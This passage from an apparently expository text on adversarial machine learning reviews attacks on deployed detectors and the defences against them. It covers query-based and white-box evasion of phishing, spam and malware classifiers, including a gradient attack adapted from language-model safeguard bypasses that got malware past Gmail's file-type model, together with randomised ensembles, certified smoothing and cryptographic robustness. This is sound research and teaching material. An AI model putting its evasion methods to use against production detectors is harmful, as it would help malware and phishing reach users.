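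Whether thousands of queries are a serious obstacle depends on the system and on what else the attacker could do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial perturbations. They also examined phishing pages obtained from a security company whose detector used deep learning. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and in a smaller sample that the researchers studied closely, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

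*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses 100 of the pages, points out that the researchers had to infer the attackers' methods, which only the attackers could confirm. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

A study of a 2021 contest suggests that the number of queries is also a poor measure of the time and effort an attack takes. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. A criminal with a campaign to run might well prefer making the extra 288 queries to waiting.

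Queries to a deployed system can reveal much less than queries to a laboratory model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on volume, including repeated queries. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so an attacker may not learn which model flagged an input or what triggered it. Network intrusion detectors are even harder to probe because they aren't designed to return results to outsiders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical there, and that blind changes, made without the model or any queries, are the more realistic threat.

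A service can also monitor queries for signs of an attack. Query attacks send long runs of nearly identical inputs, and an attacker trying to average out noise in the scores sends the same input repeatedly. Fu and colleagues note that defences that check the history of queries limit how many an attacker can make. Noisy or misleading scores therefore have some value even when a patient attacker could defeat them, because the attacker needs more queries and each one is another chance to detect the attack.

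Google's malware scanning for Gmail used Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type and sends it to the right specialised scanner. Google had published Magika, and in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) confirmed that Gmail was running the same weights. Because those weights were public, they could mount a full white-box attack on a production system, with Gmail's permission.

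The attack adapts a method for bypassing the safeguards of language models. For each byte the attacker may change, the attack uses the gradient to find the most promising replacements. It tries a random batch of these, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. Magika then sent the malware to the wrong scanner, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such files could pass through the whole Gmail pipeline.

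Nasr and colleagues then worked with Google on a replacement that keeps a small set of secrets from the attacker. An attacker with substantial resources succeeded against this version only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. Google has put it into use. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make attacks hard enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have removed the vulnerability.

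The 20% figure is not an upper limit, however. A perturbation budget makes sense for a photograph because a large change would alter what people see. A malware file doesn't have to look the same to a person, so an attacker can change a thousand of its bytes as long as the program still runs.

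## When secrecy or randomness can help in principle

The secrets in Google's new file detector make attacks harder, but only tests support this, and a better attack could overturn that conclusion. Theorems can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. Some theorems assume the attacker knows everything about a defence except its next random draw, and others assume the attacker has limited computing power.

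### A game with two classifiers

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, A and B, that both label an image correctly. Within the budget, one perturbation fools only A, another fools only B, and none fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one always succeeds, so robust accuracy on the image is 0%. If the defender instead chooses between them with a fair coin toss before each prediction, either perturbation works only half the time, and robust accuracy rises to 50%, even if the attacker knows both classifiers and the odds. An uneven coin would do worse, because the attacker would target the classifier used more often.

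The coin protects much less if the attacker can try again. With five independent tries, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability $1 - (1/2)^5$, or 97%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor" and recommends making the random choice once and keeping it.

In the two-classifier game, this helps only against an attacker who keeps sending the same image. The table shows the attacker's chance of at least one success.

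| Tries | New toss each time | One secret toss, same perturbation repeated | One secret toss, perturbations alternated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 100% |

A single secret toss is a secret key of one bit, and one failed attack reveals it.

The game also assumes that no perturbation fools both classifiers, which is a strong condition. Suppose A is the 784-pixel linear classifier, B is another with weights of the same size, and both give the clean image a score of +1. The signs of their weights agree on a share $a$ of the pixels. If the attacker changes only those pixels, both scores fall by $3.92a$, so both labels flip when $a$ is above 25.5%. Two classifiers with unrelated weights agree in sign on about half the pixels, so one perturbation fools both. To prevent this, their signs would have to differ on about three-quarters of the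 pixels, which would be odd for two good classifiers trained on the same task.

The condition is easier to meet with a smaller perturbation budget. A perturbation of 0.03 per pixel is barely enough to fool either classifier alone, and it fools both only if they agree on more than 85% of the pixels. Randomness therefore helps most when each classifier is already close to robust.

### Can a random classifier beat every fixed one?

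In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that a defender can improve on any deterministic two-class classifier by randomising. They took a classifier $h_1$, the best attack on it, and the classifier $h_2$ that does best against that attack. Using $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise gives a lower worst-case risk than using $h_1$ alone. They also proved that the game between attacker and defender has no equilibrium if neither randomises, because one of them can always gain by changing its choice.

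Both results assume that the attacker incurs a penalty, with weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, for changing an image. When the penalty is the same for every changed image, $\alpha$ has to lie between $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ and 1. This range shrinks to nothing as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who faces no penalty. Similarly, secrecy helped Biggio and colleagues' spam filter because each change to a message reduced the spammer's payoff.

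Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let both sides randomise. They assume a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, as the error rate of an ordinary network does. They show that the lowest risk a defender can guarantee after publishing a mixture of classifiers equals the highest risk an attacker can guarantee without seeing the defender's choice. The game therefore always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy. It has exact equilibria under further conditions, for example if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers.

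This result undermines the argument from secrecy because it means that some randomised attack, chosen without seeing the classifier, does at least as much damage to every available classifier as a fully informed attacker does to the best mixture. But the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find this attack, and Meunier and colleagues note that even finding the worst perturbation for a known mixture is usually computationally intractable.

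It also doesn't show that random classifiers are better than deterministic ones. Meunier and colleagues illustrate their theory with inputs that are single numbers. Half the inputs are at 0 and belong to class −1. The rest are split evenly between −1 and +1 and belong to class +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier predicts class +1 only for inputs below −0.5, and the other only for inputs above 0.5. Each has 75% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, but choosing between them at random with equal probability gives 25% robust accuracy.

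A classifier that ignores its input and always answers −1 does better, with 50%. More generally, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic one is at least as robust. The deterministic classifier answers +1 whenever the random one does so with probability above some threshold. For a random choice among finitely many classifiers, the risk is exactly the average of the risks at all thresholds, so at least one threshold must do as well.

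In the example, a threshold below one half means answering +1 if either classifier does, which gives 0% robust accuracy. A higher threshold means answering +1 only if both do, which never happens, so the rule always answers −1 and gets 50%. The average is 25%, the same as the coin toss.

Randomness can still help if the defender can't build the better deterministic classifier. For example, a defender limited to straight decision boundaries may gain by choosing between two of them at random.

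With three or more classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one. Take three equally common images from three different classes. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each of the three ambiguous pictures a single label. An image is safe only if its class wins both of the ambiguous pictures that it can become, and at most one class can do that. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 33%. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels gets 50%. (With only two classes, two of the three images would share a label and wouldn't compete.)

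In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study such conflicts. They identified three conditions on the data that are necessary for randomness to help, and built several examples in which it greatly lowers the best achievable risk. But these conflicts arise only when images from different classes are very close together. People can still recognise most photographs after a perturbation of 8/255, so such conflicts are probably rare at that budget. Meunier and colleagues point out that if the classes are far enough apart, some deterministic classifier is optimal.

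### Ensembles that only looked robust

Pinot and colleagues also based a practical defence, boosted adversarial training, on their proof. It trains one network adversarially and a second on images perturbed to fool the first, then picks one of the two at random for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble had 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack accounted for the randomness by using the exact average loss over the two networks.

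Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the average loss is the wrong objective for attacking a randomised ensemble. Suppose an image is 0.8 from the decision boundaries of two linear classifiers, the boundaries are at right angles, and the attacker may move the image by a distance of 1. Moving straight towards either boundary fools that classifier and halves the ensemble's accuracy on the image. Following the average gradient moves the image only 0.71 towards each boundary, which fools neither classifier. Yet the average cross-entropy is higher after this step (0.65) than after the step that fools one classifier (0.58), if each classifier's score is the distance to its boundary. PGD therefore misses perturbations that work even when it maximises the average loss correctly.

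Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each, it finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary, much as DeepFool does, and moves the current perturbation far enough in that direction to try to fool that classifier too. It then scales the result back to the allowed size and keeps it only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. They proved that if every member of a linear two-class ensemble labels an image correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists. PGD on the average loss doesn't have this guarantee.

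The table shows percentage accuracy with a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random ensemble, PGD on the average loss | Random ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
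| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

On every dataset, the ensemble looked more than 10 points better than the single network under PGD but was worse under ARC. Restarting PGD from ten random points made the attack slightly weaker on CIFAR-10, because a higher average loss didn't mean more errors.

A formula from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues helps to explain the result. For each image, they take the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool separately and subtract the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. They call this the *matching penny gap*, $\pi$, after a game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. In the two-classifier game it is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. If $R$ is the error rate under the best attack, then for a mixture $\mu$ of classifiers $h$

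$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu}[R(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)].$$

The mixture's robust accuracy is thus the average robust accuracy of its members plus the average gap. A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the best member's robust accuracy and the members' average.

The CIFAR-10 ensemble used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time. If the second network has almost no robustness of its own, the weighted average of the two networks' robust accuracies is about $0.9 \times 45.7$, or 41.1%. The ensemble's accuracy under the ARC attack was 40.7%, close to that average, so the random choice apparently added no robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the ensemble was most robust when the defender always used the adversarially trained network.

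They also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives the members of an ensemble different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy against ordinary PGD perturbations computed on the others. PGD on the average loss reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. Low transfer between networks therefore doesn't rule out a perturbation that fools several of them at once, which would weaken a defence that chooses among them at random. DRIFT, the defence that trains its filters to have dissimilar gradients, has been tested only with attacks that average over the random choice, so ARC would be a useful test of it.

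Choosing an ensemble member at random has one advantage over averaging the members' scores. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, and gives an example in which averaging produces a classifier less robust than any of its members.

### Randomised smoothing

Defences that come with a guarantee use randomness differently. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network $f$, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a perturbation this method can withstand.

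Suppose there are two classes and the network $f$ labels noisy copies of an image $x$ correctly with probability $p > 1/2$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the smoothed answer stays correct as long as $f$ still labels more than half of the noisy copies of $x + \delta$ correctly. The proof covers every network by using the worst case, the $f$ that would lose the most accuracy.

Any noisy image could have come from $x$ or from $x + \delta$. The likelihood of $x + \delta$ relative to $x$ depends only on how far the image lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it rises with that distance. The worst $f$ is therefore correct on the images furthest in the opposite direction, because the attack reduces their probability by the largest factor. A flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ separates these images from the ones $f$ gets wrong.

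Along $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the correct side to have probability $p$, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The attack moves the image $\|\delta\|_2$ closer to this boundary, so the probability of a correct answer falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

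This is above one half whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, it is 0.58. A defender who knows nothing about $f$ except $p$ cannot certify a larger radius.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, $\sigma$ and the noise distribution, because the bound covers every network and every perturbation shorter than the radius. The ideal smoothed classifier is deterministic, since $p$ is a fixed number for each image. The defender needs randomness only because nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from many noisy copies of the image. The estimate leaves a small chance, chosen in advance, that the certificate is wrong.

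Most random transformations lack this guarantee. Gaussian noise provides it because the noisy copies of $x$ and $x + \delta$ have overlapping distributions, so no network can separate them completely. Random resizing and padding turns $x$ into one of 12,528 images, and generally turns $x + \delta$ into one of 12,528 different images. So a network could label every version of $x$ correctly and every version of $x + \delta$ wrongly.

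On the 784-pixel classifier, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ gives $p = 0.998$ and a certified radius of 0.71. This radius is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which smoothing doesn't move. It corresponds to about 0.026 per pixel, the same change that DeepFool needed. Smoothing has certified the robustness the classifier already had, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 per pixel still breaks it.

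Smoothing can make a deep network more robust, but it reduces accuracy because strong noise hides detail. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| Certified $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The usual ImageNet budget allows a change of 4/255 to every colour value. For a 224 by 224 photograph, that change has an $L_2$ length of 6.1, so even the largest radius in the table doesn't cover it.

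Lucas and colleagues tested whether smoothing benefits from fresh randomness by using the same noise for every prediction. With about five noisy copies or more, the fixed and random versions were equally robust to PGD, so the protection came from the averaging. For DiffPure, one fixed noise pattern gave 67% accuracy under attack, alternating between two gave 83%, and fresh noise gave 88%. Better attacks later reduced DiffPure's accuracy much further. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports the same idea by proving that when a majority vote over enough random choices made in advance replaces a random classifier, the vote's loss under attack is closely related to the original classifier's.

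*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the guarantee to inputs that combine continuous data, such as images, with discrete data.

### Perturbations that exist but are too hard to find

Smoothing guarantees that no perturbation within the radius changes the classifier's prediction. Most ciphers offer a weaker guarantee. An attacker could break them by trying every key, but this would take too long in practice. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could be secure in the same way, so that adversarial perturbations exist but nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

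They showed that it can, using digital signatures. A signature is a short string that someone computes from a message with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, forging a signature for a new message would take far too long.

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that perturbations can fool, and attach to each input a signature and the public key for checking it. The new classifier rejects inputs whose signatures fail the check and otherwise gives the original classifier's answer. An attacker who changes the image therefore needs a new signature. The input stores the public key in an error-correcting code, so the attacker can't substitute their own key without changing more bits than the budget allows. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still find a matching signature by brute force, and because signatures are short,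 the change stays small.

The classifier contains no secret. Under the standard assumption that signatures are hard to forge, no efficient attack can raise its error rate by more than a negligible amount.

It also relies on the theorem's measure of perturbation size. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an attacker could sign a perturbed photograph with their own key and upload it, and the classifier would accept it. Under the theorem, this isn't a successful attack, because the result differs from the original input in too many bits. A real system would have to accept only trusted keys and, like Sun and Yang's watermark, mark each image before an attacker could reach it.

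Unlike most secret-key defences, signatures also make a nearly correct forgery useless. A partly correct guess at a pixel-flipping key makes a stolen network more accurate, so the attacker can see that the guess is improving. A gradient with two-thirds of its signs right can be enough to fool a classifier. A signature check doesn't reveal how close a forgery is to being correct, so an attacker can't use gradient descent to improve it.

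Garg and colleagues built another example, in which the classifier must always give an answer. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, but attackers with unlimited computing power raise its error rate to about one half. The example works only for a specially designed task. Conversely, they proved that if a classifier is safer from efficient attackers than from unlimited ones, and typical inputs are easy to generate, then there must be puzzles that are easy to generate and almost always have solutions, but that no efficient method can solve. Researchers don't yet know whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of protection.

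Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (no relation to Li's dissertation, despite the title), also limit computing power, but they study tasks instead of particular classifiers. They proved that every classification task allows at least one of the following:

- A watermark, which here means a way for a model's owner to prove ownership. The owner plants errors on secret test inputs that look like ordinary data, and someone who copies the model can't find or remove them.
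- A defence, which gives a model that either answers a batch of inputs with few errors or flags the batch as suspicious.
- A transferable attack, which efficiently produces inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every model that a defender with given resources could train.

In this theorem, the attacker's inputs must be hard to distinguish from real data, but they don't have to stay within a perturbation budget.

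The theorem also suggests that if the attacker can run $T$ steps, $T^2$ steps are enough for the defender to build a defence whenever one exists, up to constant factors. For an attacker with $10^{12}$ steps, that is around $10^{24}$.

A defence always exists for tasks with a bounded *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 784 pixels, the VC dimension is 785. The defence works even against attackers with unlimited computing power, but it may refuse to answer. Because it can refuse, its existence is consistent with PGD easily fooling the 784-pixel classifier.

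Głuch and colleagues constructed a task with a transferable attack using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. The attacker needs fewer resources than the defender and doesn't have to see the defender's model, so keeping the weights private would not stop the attack. They also proved that any task with such an attack must be hard enough to build cryptography from.
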